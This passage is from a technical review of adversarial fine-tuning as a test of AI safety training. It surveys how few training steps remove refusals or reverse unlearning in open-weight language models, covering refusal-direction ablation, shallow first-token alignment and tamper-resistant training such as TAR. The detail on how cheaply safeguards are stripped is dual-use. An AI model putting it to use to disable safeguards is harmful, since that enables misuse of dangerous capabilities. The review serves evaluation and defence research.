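# Adversarial fine-tuning as a test of safety training: how much current safeguards withstand and what a stronger test would require

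## What is adversarial fine-tuning, and what does it test?

Adversarial fine-tuning is the further training of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to remove its safeguards or restore an ability that its developer suppressed. Researchers use it as a test, mostly on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. For example, if a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, a researcher trains it a little further to try to make it comply, then checks whether it still refuses. The result is usually the number of training steps the safeguard withstood before it failed.

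### Training and its units

A language model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, its weights (or parameters), which determine how it turns input text into output text. Developers first set these weights in pretraining. They feed the model enormous amounts of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and adjust the weights so that the model gets a little better at predicting each next token. Training does this by reducing the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used 550 billion tokens to pretrain each of several small models with 6.9 billion weights.

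Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a much smaller dataset. It normally uses a lower learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each update. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) put the usual fine-tuning rate at 10 to 1,000 times lower than the average pretraining rate. Fine-tuning therefore makes small changes to a model that already has most of its abilities.

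Suppose a researcher has 1,000 training examples and feeds them to the model ten at a time. Each group of ten is a batch, and the model's weights are updated once per batch. Each update is a step. One pass through all 1,000 examples is an epoch and takes 100 steps, so three epochs take 300 steps. With batches of 100, the same three epochs would take only 30 steps, so a reader needs both the step count and the batch size to work out how many examples the model processed.

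Real runs work the same way on a larger scale. In their main attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained for two epochs on biology text, for a total of 305 million tokens, using batches of 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens each. A batch could hold at most 32,768 tokens, so the run needed at least 9,300 steps. They report up to 10,000.

An attacker can update all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning, or train a small add-on, commonly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a compressed correction to them. To a square grid of weights W with d rows and d columns, it adds the product BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. The attacker therefore trains 2dr numbers instead of d². With d = 4,096 and r = 16, that is about 131,000 numbers compared with 16.8 million, or less than 1%. This reduces the computing an attacker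 needs, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a software suite for tests of this sort, lists LoRA among the techniques that have made tampering more accessible. O'Brien and colleagues ran two of their attacks with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA.

### The safeguards, and what counts as failure

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but doesn't remove the knowledge it would use to answer them. The training has failed if the model starts answering requests it used to refuse. The usual measure is StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1. According to Hossain and colleagues, the score reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

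Unlearning goes after the knowledge. The developer takes a trained model and two collections of text, a "forget set" on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of ordinary material, and trains the model to do badly on one and well on the other. In the simplest version, which Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe among others, training minimises

L = −L_forget + L_retain

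where each term is the prediction loss on the collection it names. The minus sign makes errors on the forget set desirable. Other versions work on activations, the intermediate values that a model computes while it processes a text, and push them in a random direction whenever the dangerous subject comes up. Unlearning fails when further training brings the knowledge back, which researchers call relearning.

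Data filtering acts earlier than either. The developer removes documents on the dangerous subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the subject from the beginning rather than recover knowledge the model once had, and the safeguard fails once that teaching succeeds.

The standard measure for both unlearning and filtering is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Subject experts wrote the questions, which cover virology, genetic engineering and related fields, so that the answers are harmless but knowing them tends to go with dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25% on average. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, released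 by Meta in 2024, scored 70%, and eight unlearning methods lowered its score to between 24% and 32%. An attack succeeds to the extent that it raises the score back towards 70%.

Neither WMDP-Bio nor StrongREJECT measures danger directly. WMDP-Bio tests recall of facts but not laboratory skill, planning or tool use. Its answers can also be partly guessed. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer earned 46%, and switched to versions of the test that remove such shortcuts. StrongREJECT can give a high score to an answer that is specific and convincing but wrong. This problem is worse when crude fine-tuning damages the model, because the result can be a model that complies with every request but can do very little. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its previous score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

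### Open-weight models and closed ones

The most obvious reason to run the test is to find out what happens after an open-weight release, when anyone can download, run and alter the model's weights. A company that keeps its weights private can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse and ban offenders. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), little of this carries over to open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can run them without the filters and nobody can monitor all the copies.

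A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues were writing.

The only remaining protection is inside the weights, which fine-tuning changes directly. A test that uses only prompts measures the safeguard against a weaker attack than the released model will face. Yet Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, that was reported to have undergone adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Attackers can also fine-tune some closed models, either by stealing the weights or by using a fine-tuning service that the company sells.

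The test is also useful, though less obviously, for closed models in general, because evaluators normally look for harmful behaviour by writing prompts and cannot try them all. Che and colleagues point out that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour evaluators find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that exists. Engineers deal with a comparable problem by testing buildings under loads well above those they expect, and Che and colleagues propose fine-tuning as a similar test for language models.

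They tested the idea on 65 unlearned versions of Llama 3 with 11 attacks, five of which used only prompts. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much biology knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. Team members at the UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack that they had kept private from the others, and fine-tuning still did as well or better on 60 of the 65. This is decent evidence that fine-tuning gives a pessimistic estimate of what an unforeseen prompt could extract. However, all the versions come from a single 2024 model, and the parallel experiment on refusals covered only nine models.

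Casper (2025) concludes in the conference talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* that resistance to brief fine-tuning could support a safety case, a structured argument that a closed model's risk is acceptable. Prompts probably cannot bring out a capability that fine-tuning cannot. But when fine-tuning does bring out a capability, a prompt still might not, and users of a closed model may have only prompts.

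### Safeguards lost by accident

Many people fine-tune open-weight models with no hostile purpose. A firm may want a model to handle its own documents or write in its house style. Hossain and colleagues distinguish accidental from malicious tampering by intent. In accidental tampering, the developer wants better performance on a harmless task, and the loss of safety is a side effect.

O'Brien and colleagues measured this side effect by repeating their attack with general encyclopaedia text instead of biology text. One safeguard they tested, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on harmful material and preserves them on everything else. Training on the unrelated text quickly disabled it. The models with filtered training data gained no biology knowledge. An attacker who can undo a safeguard with harmless text does not need to collect dangerous documents.

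It is less clear why some harmless text weakens safeguards more than other text does. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points to sentence structure. In one experiment, the researchers retrained an unlearned model on one of two collections. The first shared its syntax with the forgotten text, and the second with the questions used to test the model afterward. The first restored almost everything in about 24 steps, and the second restored much less. If that holds generally, a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could bring back removed knowledge merely because those documents share sentence patterns with the forgotten text.

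### What the speed of relearning shows

Teaching a model a new capability takes many more examples than removing a shallow safeguard that blocks a capability it already has. Researchers use this difference to infer whether a safeguard removed a capability or hid it, without inspecting the model's internals.

Jain and colleagues provided the standard account of how fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it. In 2023, they studied very small models whose abilities they could fully control, and found that fine-tuning seldom altered an ability and mostly added what they called a "wrapper" on top of it. In some cases, deleting 5 to 15 neurons, the model's basic computing units, restored the old ability.

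They then trained small story-writing models to stop producing plot twists, retrained them to produce twists again, and compared them with a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. The fairest comparison is with the two models that started retraining at the same level as the control, with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, those two wrote twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, and the control did so in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 81% for the two models and 44% for the control, which needed about 3,000 steps to reach 81%.

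Those were toy models, and their training could have been too weak to imitate real ignorance. Lee and colleagues addressed that possibility in 2025 with a stricter design. They trained one model of 100 million weights on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages, until the statistical distance between their predictions was close to zero. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the oracle. All three models now behaved almost identically.

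Lee and colleagues then trained each model on Korean for up to 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the model that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. A second experiment, with multiplication and division in place of Korean, gave the same result. Since the models' outputs had matched before this training, the bilingual model's weights must still have contained something useful for Korean. So fast relearning is good evidence of hidden knowledge, and learning at the pace of a model that never saw the material suggests that the knowledge is absent.

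This reasoning depends on the control. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object to relearning time as a measure because it is usually used without one. If knowledge returns after 200 steps, nobody can tell from that number alone whether it had been hidden or removed. They add that some defences work by making fine-tuning slow or difficult, so relearning takes more steps even though no knowledge has been removed. This concern has grown now that *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes delay an explicit goal of training.

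Work on image generators shows how such a delay might look. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned models with a control retrained without the forgotten images. Every unlearned model recovered the forgotten feature more readily than the control on photographs of celebrities, but recovered less than the control on handwritten digits. No model can have less knowledge of a subject than one never trained on it, so the digits result probably reflects some obstacle to learning.

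Deeb and Roger's own test avoids counting steps. They start from a strict definition. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, let θ be the model's weights after training, and let U be the unlearning procedure. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In words, the weights after unlearning would look no different had the true answer been the other one.

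To approximate this, they take a collection of unrelated facts, unlearn all of them, retrain the model on four fifths and test it on the remaining fifth. None of the test facts follows from the others, so the retraining cannot teach them, and any that come back must have remained in the weights. For facts from pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tried that had preserved the model's other abilities. These experiments also mainly used Llama 3. In 2025, Che and colleagues broke all eight of the unlearning methods they tested on that model.

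Researchers differ on when knowledge counts as removed rather than hidden. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts it as erased once no prompt, password or trigger can recover it. Unlearning meets that standard, although the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. The standard may be enough for a closed model whose users can only send prompts. An open-weight model has to meet a stricter one, that fine-tuning can't recover the knowledge either, because anyone who can download the weights can also retrain them.

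## How many steps do ordinary refusal training and unlearning withstand?

Ordinary refusal training and unlearning both fail quickly under adversarial fine-tuning. Researchers have removed most of a model's refusals in six steps and reversed unlearning in 16. Some unlearning methods from 2026 withstand more steps, but the unlearned knowledge still returns when the attacker keeps training.

### Refusal training

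The best-known evidence on refusals concerns models that are now several generations old. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then tested each model on 330 different harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

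Fine-tuning on ten examples, each shown five times, raised the share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which has 7 billion weights. This takes at most 50 steps, and fewer if a batch holds more than one example. With 100 examples, the Llama model reached 80%. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, so the researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which charged them less than $0.20.

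Two other studies from the same year found the same effect in other models. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, used 100 examples and about one hour on a single graphics processor (GPU) to make eight models from five organisations comply with harmful requests. The examples were single questions in English, yet the models also complied in other languages and in longer conversations. So the training had weakened the models' general tendency to refuse, not just taught them to answer certain questions.

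In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) found that a larger model was no more resistant to fine-tuning. With one GPU and less than $200, they reduced the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests. Its scores on two general tests barely changed, so the attack removed refusals without breaking the model.

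These studies give their budgets in examples, hours and dollars, but Qi, Panda and colleagues counted steps in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on harmful examples in batches of 64, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. Those steps presented 384 examples, counting repeats, compared with 50 in the ten-example attack of 2023, so the lower step count doesn't mean the attacker used less data.

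These results all come from models released before 2025, and developers have changed their refusal training since then. But when Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models in 2026, fine-tuning still removed refusals from newer models.

### Unlearning

The broadest comparison so far suggests that unlearning isn't much harder to reverse than refusal training, even though it targets the knowledge itself. Che and colleagues tried eight unlearning methods on Llama 3, and fine-tuning could undo all of them within 16 steps.

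The eight methods work in different ways. Two are the basic versions from the previous section: gradient difference, which works on the prediction loss, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes activations in a random direction. A third combines RMU with latent adversarial training, which perturbs the activations towards harmful outputs while the model trains. The other five are a form of circuit breaking, a method that trains the model to respond as if it knew nothing of the subject, a method that projects the weights away from the dangerous material, and two methods designed specifically to resist fine-tuning. Since such different methods all failed, the weakness probably doesn't come from one badly chosen loss function. All the tests used the same model, though, so they give less evidence about how the result varies between models.

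A count of 16 steps can't show whether the attack uncovered this knowledge or taught it again. Deeb and Roger designed their test to answer that question.

The researchers' method needs facts that don't depend on one another. One collection had questions about the years of twentieth-century events, since knowing when a treaty was signed doesn't help with the date of an unrelated earthquake. Other collections came from a general knowledge test and from WMDP, after the researchers had removed questions that revealed the answers to other questions. They retrained the unlearned model on four fifths of each collection and tested it on the rest.

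Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 four-option questions correctly, and unlearning lowers this to 30%. An attacker then retrains the model on the facts behind 400 of the questions and tests it on the other 100. If it gets 72% of those right, it has recovered 90% of its original accuracy on facts the attacker did not reteach. If unlearning had removed those facts, the model would score about 25% by guessing, no matter how well it learned the other 400.

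Deeb and Roger tested unlearning by gradient difference, by RMU and by training the model towards randomly chosen wrong answers. Retraining on 400 facts from pretraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on the rest. The best explanation is that unlearning had suppressed all the facts through a shared mechanism, which retraining on some of them reversed. If the methods had erased each fact separately, retraining on some would not have restored the others.

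The design is less informative when the held-out facts don't return, because they may be gone or the retraining may have been too weak to bring them back. It also tests only the recall of separate facts. Much dangerous knowledge is connected and hard to divide into independent pieces, such as the reasons one laboratory step must follow another.

For one of their datasets, Deeb and Roger invented birthdays for fictional people, taught them to the model by fine-tuning and then tried to make the model unlearn them. Retraining recovered less of this knowledge than of facts learned in pretraining. They concluded that tests on recently taught facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. Many unlearning papers still use such tests, because inventing the facts makes it easy to train a control model that never saw them.

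### The budgets of 2026

Attacks in recent unlearning papers are still short. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) used 64 steps. It proposes CLReg, an addition to existing unlearning methods that pushes the model's activations on forgotten text away from its activations on retained text. The main relearning test uses a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights and TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The attacker trains on 40 of the 400 forgotten question-answer pairs in batches of four, so 64 steps go through the 40 pairs about six times.

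SimNPO, an unlearning method that trains the model to give forgotten answers a low probability, failed early when used without CLReg. After 32 steps, the probability of the forgotten answers had risen 53% of the way back to its level before unlearning. Since the attacker trained on only a tenth of the answers, most of that rise must have come from the others. This resembles Deeb and Roger's test, but the facts here are less independent, because the 40 pairs come at random from about 20 authors and one answer about an author can contain hints to others about the same author.

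CLReg slowed relearning. Tang and Khanna score the recovery curve from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (complete and immediate recovery). Across three runs, CLReg lowered SimNPO's average score from 0.33 to 0.23. But the curves with and without CLReg converged by step 64, and the score favours a slow start. It gives equal weight to the intervals between measurements at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, so the first eight steps make up four sevenths of it. A safeguard that held for eight steps and failed completely by the 64th could still get a low score. Tang and Khanna conclude that CLReg delays relearning but doesn't prevent it.

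Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, capped their attacks at 500 steps. They attacked 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model with 50 documents on biology or computer security, shown five times in batches of four. If each document counts as one example, each attack took only about 63 steps and never reached the cap. Their attacks may therefore have been almost the same length as Tang and Khanna's, which that paper gives as 64 steps.

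It was enough to restore 27 percentage points of accuracy to the model that had undergone RMU and 30 points to one that had undergone a variant of RMU, nearly all the accuracy the two methods had removed. Ataee and Triantafillou report the losses as percentages of the original score, which was about 56%, judging by the models that fell to chance level. On that estimate, RMU had removed about 27 points and the variant about 30.

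The longest of these attacks is in Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They also used TOFU, with a Llama 3.2 model of 1 billion weights, but let the attacker train on both the forgotten and the retained pairs for up to ten epochs. They measured recovery by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If k is the smallest number of tokens that is enough, and the answer has n tokens, then

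extraction strength = 1 − k/n

A model scores 0.75 if it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, and close to 0 if it needs nearly the whole answer.

The RMU model's score rose from 0.035 to 0.461 after one epoch and to 0.999 after ten, by which point it could recite practically every forgotten answer. With negative preference optimisation (NPO), from which SimNPO derives, the score rose more slowly, to 0.137 after one epoch and 0.820 after ten. Chen and colleagues' own method sets to zero the weights that matter more for forgotten text than for retained text. Its model scored 0.120 and 0.752 at the same points. Even before the attack, however, that model scored only 0.405 for general usefulness on the benchmark, compared with 0.593 for a model trained without the forgotten pairs.

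Chen and colleagues conclude that the knowledge returns under every method if the attacker trains for enough epochs. They tested only three methods on one small model, but none of the other 2026 results contradict their conclusion. After unlearning with NPO, very little knowledge returned in Tang and Khanna's 64-step attack. That result alone could make NPO look robust, but the ten-epoch result makes it more likely that the shorter attack stopped too soon, although the two tests used different models and training data.

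It is unclear how many steps the ten epochs took, because Chen and colleagues give figures that imply two different batch sizes. They mention batches of 32 for one attack, in which case ten epochs on TOFU's 4,000 pairs would take 1,250 steps. Elsewhere they say that one epoch on the 400 forgotten pairs takes about 50 steps, which implies batches of eight and would bring the total to 5,000. Either way, the attack was many times longer than the others.

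The table lists these budgets with the earlier ones. The values in the last column are not comparable across rows because the results use different measures.

| Safeguard | Model | Attack budget | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 examples, 5 epochs, under $0.20 | Harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8% | Qi, Zeng and colleagues |
| Refusal training | Llama 2 chat, 7 billion weights | 10 examples, 5 epochs | Harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 50% | Qi, Zeng and colleagues |
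| Refusal training | Eight chat models | 100 examples, about 1 GPU-hour | Models complied, including in other languages | Yang, Wang and colleagues |
| Refusal training | Llama 2 chat, 70 billion weights | One GPU, under $200 | Refusals fell to about 1% | Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish |
| Refusal training | Llama 2 chat, 7 billion weights | 6 steps of 64 examples | Harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% | Qi, Panda and colleagues |
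| Eight unlearning methods | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 16 steps | Fine-tuning undid the unlearning | Che and colleagues |
| Three unlearning methods | Mainly Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Retraining on four fifths of the facts | At least 88% of original accuracy returned on the other fifth | Deeb and Roger |
| SimNPO | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 32 steps of 4 examples | 53% of the gap closed | Tang and Khanna |
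| RMU | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 50 documents, 5 epochs, at most 500 steps | Accuracy rose by 27 points | Ataee and Triantafillou |
| RMU | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 10 epochs | Extraction strength rose from 0.035 to 0.999 | Chen and colleagues |
| NPO | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 10 epochs | Extraction strength rose from 0.085 to 0.820 | Chen and colleagues |

### What a small budget can and cannot show

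A short attack that succeeds is strong evidence that the safeguard had only hidden the knowledge. Chen and colleagues ran the same attack on a control model that had never trained on the forgotten authors. One epoch raised the control model's extraction strength from 0.060 to 0.068, while the RMU model's rose to 0.461. A single epoch is too little to teach a new subject, so almost everything the RMU model gained must have been in the model already.

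Longer attacks make this distinction harder to draw. After ten epochs, the control had reached 0.365 by learning the answers, so part of every other model's recovery was new learning too. The unlearned models were still far ahead, at 0.752 or more. For NPO and for Chen and colleagues' own method, that lead was larger after ten epochs than after five, so an attack that stopped at five would have understated how much hidden knowledge the models still held.

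Short attacks are therefore good at exposing weak safeguards, but a failed attack is poor evidence that a safeguard is strong, because attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

Accuracy may recover little because the unlearning did nothing. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiment, three methods had left the model practically unchanged, so relearning moved its accuracy by less than one point. After three other methods, accuracy recovered by about one point or less because they had badly damaged the model, including its general abilities. Ranked by recovery alone, both groups would look far more robust than RMU.

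The attack may also have been badly tuned. Chen and colleagues varied only the learning rate, keeping the number of steps fixed. At half their usual rate, the RMU model's score rose only from 0.035 to 0.047. At the usual rate it reached 0.461, and at double the rate 0.611. Researchers who tried only the lowest rate could have reported that RMU withstood a full epoch of training.

Results can also vary between two versions of the same safeguard. Chen and colleagues made two RMU versions of the 1-billion-weight model and attacked each with one epoch on the forgotten pairs, about 50 steps. One version's score rose from 0.056 to 0.420, while the other's rose only from 0.035 to 0.038. The claim that RMU survives 50 steps would therefore be true of only one of them.

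Ataee and Triantafillou say relearning attacks deliberately use little compute, so that recovery reflects how easily the behaviour returns. They expect a stronger attack to recover more from every model, and therefore claim only to rank methods under one fixed budget. That is reasonable for choosing between methods, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how far a persistent attacker would get. Such an attacker could use far more resources than these attacks do. Chen and colleagues report that their shortest attack took about half an hour for the 1-billion-weight model and a little over an hour for one with 14 billion.

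TOFU results also call for caution because models learn its facts about invented authors through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that in this situation unlearning looks more effective than it is. Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish untraining, which removes the effect of particular training examples, from unlearning, which removes a whole concept, and they consider TOFU closer to untraining. Results for WMDP, where the knowledge comes from pretraining, therefore deserve more weight in judging whether a safeguard would keep dangerous knowledge out of reach.

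### A thin wrapper over intact abilities

The usual explanation for these small numbers is the wrapper that Jain and colleagues described in 2023. If the underlying ability is intact, an attacker has to disrupt only the wrapper, and both building and removing it take little training.

Their own evidence came from very small models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found something similar in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each, refusal depended largely on one direction in the model's activations. Erasing that direction made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Given this dependence, it is not surprising that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can disable refusal.

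For unlearning, some of the clearest evidence comes from attacks that use no dangerous text. Chen and colleagues used RMU to make Zephyr, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, unlearn the computer-security knowledge tested by WMDP. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 44.6% to 27.0%, then rose to 42.4% after they fine-tuned it for one epoch on retained material only. The retained material was not supposed to teach the answers, and the same training did not improve the original model's score, so the knowledge must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

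Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, also suggest that RMU's random direction keeps the model from using what it knows by flooding the activations with noise. When they replaced the random direction with one associated with truthful answers, Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP still fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, and its score on a test of truthfulness rose from 55.0% to 62.3%. RMU seems to add a signal of the developer's choice on top of the knowledge. This evidence is indirect, since a model could in principle gain a new behaviour and lose the old knowledge at the same time.

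Chen and colleagues also offer an account of why harmless text can wear the wrapper away. Take one layer of a model that multiplies an input vector x by a grid of weights W to give an output y. During training, the size of the change to a single weight depends on

∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂y_i) · x_j

where L is the loss and x_j is the input that the weight multiplies. If x_j is close to zero on the attacker's text, the weight hardly moves. A change to weights that only the forgotten subject activates should therefore survive training on other subjects. If a method spreads its changes over weights that ordinary text also uses, ordinary training will gradually undo them.

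They turned this into a score for how well a method's changes target the right weights, and compared it with recovery in 30 unlearned models. The rank correlation was −0.78, so better-targeted changes went with less recovery. The total distance the weights moved was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of −0.36. In one check, random noise moved the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model almost as far as the researchers' own method did, but lowered its accuracy on computer security only from 58.3% to 56.2%.

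This account explains accidental relearning better than deliberate attacks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that text on the forgotten subject activates the protected weights again, so an attacker who has such text can change them through training. Other proposals from 2026 also report less recovery. One is Choi, Kim and colleagues' *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), which changes how training updates each weight matrix but leaves the loss function unchanged.

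Researchers often infer the wrapper from an ability's quick return, then use the wrapper to explain why it returned quickly. This is circular unless other evidence shows that the ability was still there. The single refusal direction, Deeb and Roger's held-out facts and the recovery on harmless text all provide such evidence, but none of it is enough to predict how many steps a given safeguard will last. The wrapper account also fits Chen and colleagues' method poorly, because that method deletes weights. The knowledge still returned much faster than the control learned it, perhaps because the remaining weights held enough of it to rebuild the rest.

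### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for refusals. They argue that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and has little effect on what follows, a problem they call shallow safety alignment. The first tokens matter because a language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. An answer that begins with "I cannot" naturally continues as a refusal, and one that begins with "Sure, here is" as compliance.

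They compared chat models with their base models, which had had no refusal training. The two assigned very different probabilities to the first few tokens of harmful answers, but much more similar probabilities to later tokens. They also found that starting a Llama 2 base model's answers with a short refusal reduced its rate of harmful answers from about two thirds to a few per cent. The base model could already continue a refusal, and refusal training had mostly added the tendency to start one.

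The reverse also worked. The Llama 2 chat model almost never gave harmful answers by itself, but when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued in more than 40% of cases. Fine-tuning on harmful examples made its largest changes at these first tokens. This fits the collapse in six steps, since the attacker has to change only how answers begin.

The best evidence that changes to the first few tokens of an answer cause the loss of safety comes from an experiment in which Qi, Panda and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning attack with a penalty on those changes. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples had raised the Llama 2 model's rate of harmful answers to almost 90%, but with the penalty it stayed below 5%. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose such a penalty on its customers. The penalty offers no protection for an open-weight model,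 because the attacker runs the training and would leave it out.

They also tried to make refusals deeper by training the model to return to refusing after a harmful beginning. This helped a lot when someone supplied the first tokens, but the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. So shallowness explains why refusals fail so fast, but it probably isn't the only reason they fail. The experiments used Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, both released before 2025, and newer refusal training may work differently.

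The explanation also doesn't apply easily to unlearning. An answer to a WMDP question can be a single letter, so there is no opening phrase for the attacker to change, but 16 steps were enough there too.

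## Do training methods designed to resist fine-tuning hold up when others test them?

Training methods designed to resist fine-tuning mostly do not hold up when others test them. In 2024, two groups reported safeguards that survived thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning or thousands of harmful examples. Other researchers repeated the attacks with small changes, and both safeguards largely failed. In outside tests, the best methods seem to last several hundred steps, far fewer than originally claimed but more than the 6 to 16 steps that can undo ordinary refusal training and unlearning.

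### TAR: training against a simulated attacker

The idea began with *Self-Destructing Models*, a 2023 paper by Henderson and colleagues. They used meta-learning, a kind of training that shapes how a model will respond to later training. It is usually used to find weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps, but they looked for weights from which a harmful task would be hard to learn. They worked with BERT-style models, an older kind of language model that mostly analyses text rather than writing it.

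*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to chat models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Its method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), has two stages.

The first stage installs an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this is an unlearning method similar to RMU. It assigns each token a fixed random direction and trains the model's activations on dangerous text to point in that direction, while preserving its predictions on other text. This stage alone offers little resistance to fine-tuning. It lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average.

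The second stage makes the safeguard harder to remove. It repeats the following round 750 times:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. At intervals during the attack, measure how well the safeguard still works in the copy, and calculate which change to the weights would make it work better.
3. Calculate which change would keep the original model useful on harmless text.
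4. Discard the copy and apply both changes to the original model. This is the outer update.

Training therefore includes about 48,000 steps of simulated attack. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack and E for the average over such attacks. The tamper-resistance term, L_TR, is low if the safeguard still works after the attack. The retain term, L_retain, measures damage to the model's general abilities. It adds the prediction loss on harmless text to the squared distance between the model's current activations and those it had after the first stage.

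The two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness. Tamirisa and colleagues chose 4 for resistance and 1 for usefulness. Setting both to 1 raised the model's general knowledge score from 54.7% to 62.5%, but also raised its accuracy on dangerous biology after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

An exact version of step 2 would have to calculate how each change to the original weights alters all 64 updates of the attack, which would take too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR approximates this by writing the attacked weights as θ + Δ and treating Δ, the attacker's change, as fixed, although it actually depends on θ. It can then compute the update that would help at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the original weights.

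The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had simply tried to maximise the attacker's prediction loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did the same, the model learned to make that loss very large during the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If token i has probability p_i, then

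H = −Σ p_i log p_i

TAR's loss trains the model to have high entropy on dangerous text even after an attack. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so an attacker who has fine-tuned the model should still get random guesses. With this loss, the model eventually resisted all 64 steps of the simulated attack.

The method also seemed to resist fine-tuning for much longer. In one test, it kept the attacker's loss high for 1,000 steps, whereas an ordinary unlearning method failed in fewer than 20. Tamirisa and colleagues tested it against 28 attackers, most of which fine-tuned for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. Early versions of the paper reported that average accuracy on WMDP-Bio after these attacks was 31.3%, compared with 57.7% for RMU and the 25% expected from guessing.

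The results for refusals were much weaker. On average across five fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded about 64% of the time against the attacked TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama 3 after the same attacks.

### RepNoise and other methods that change activations

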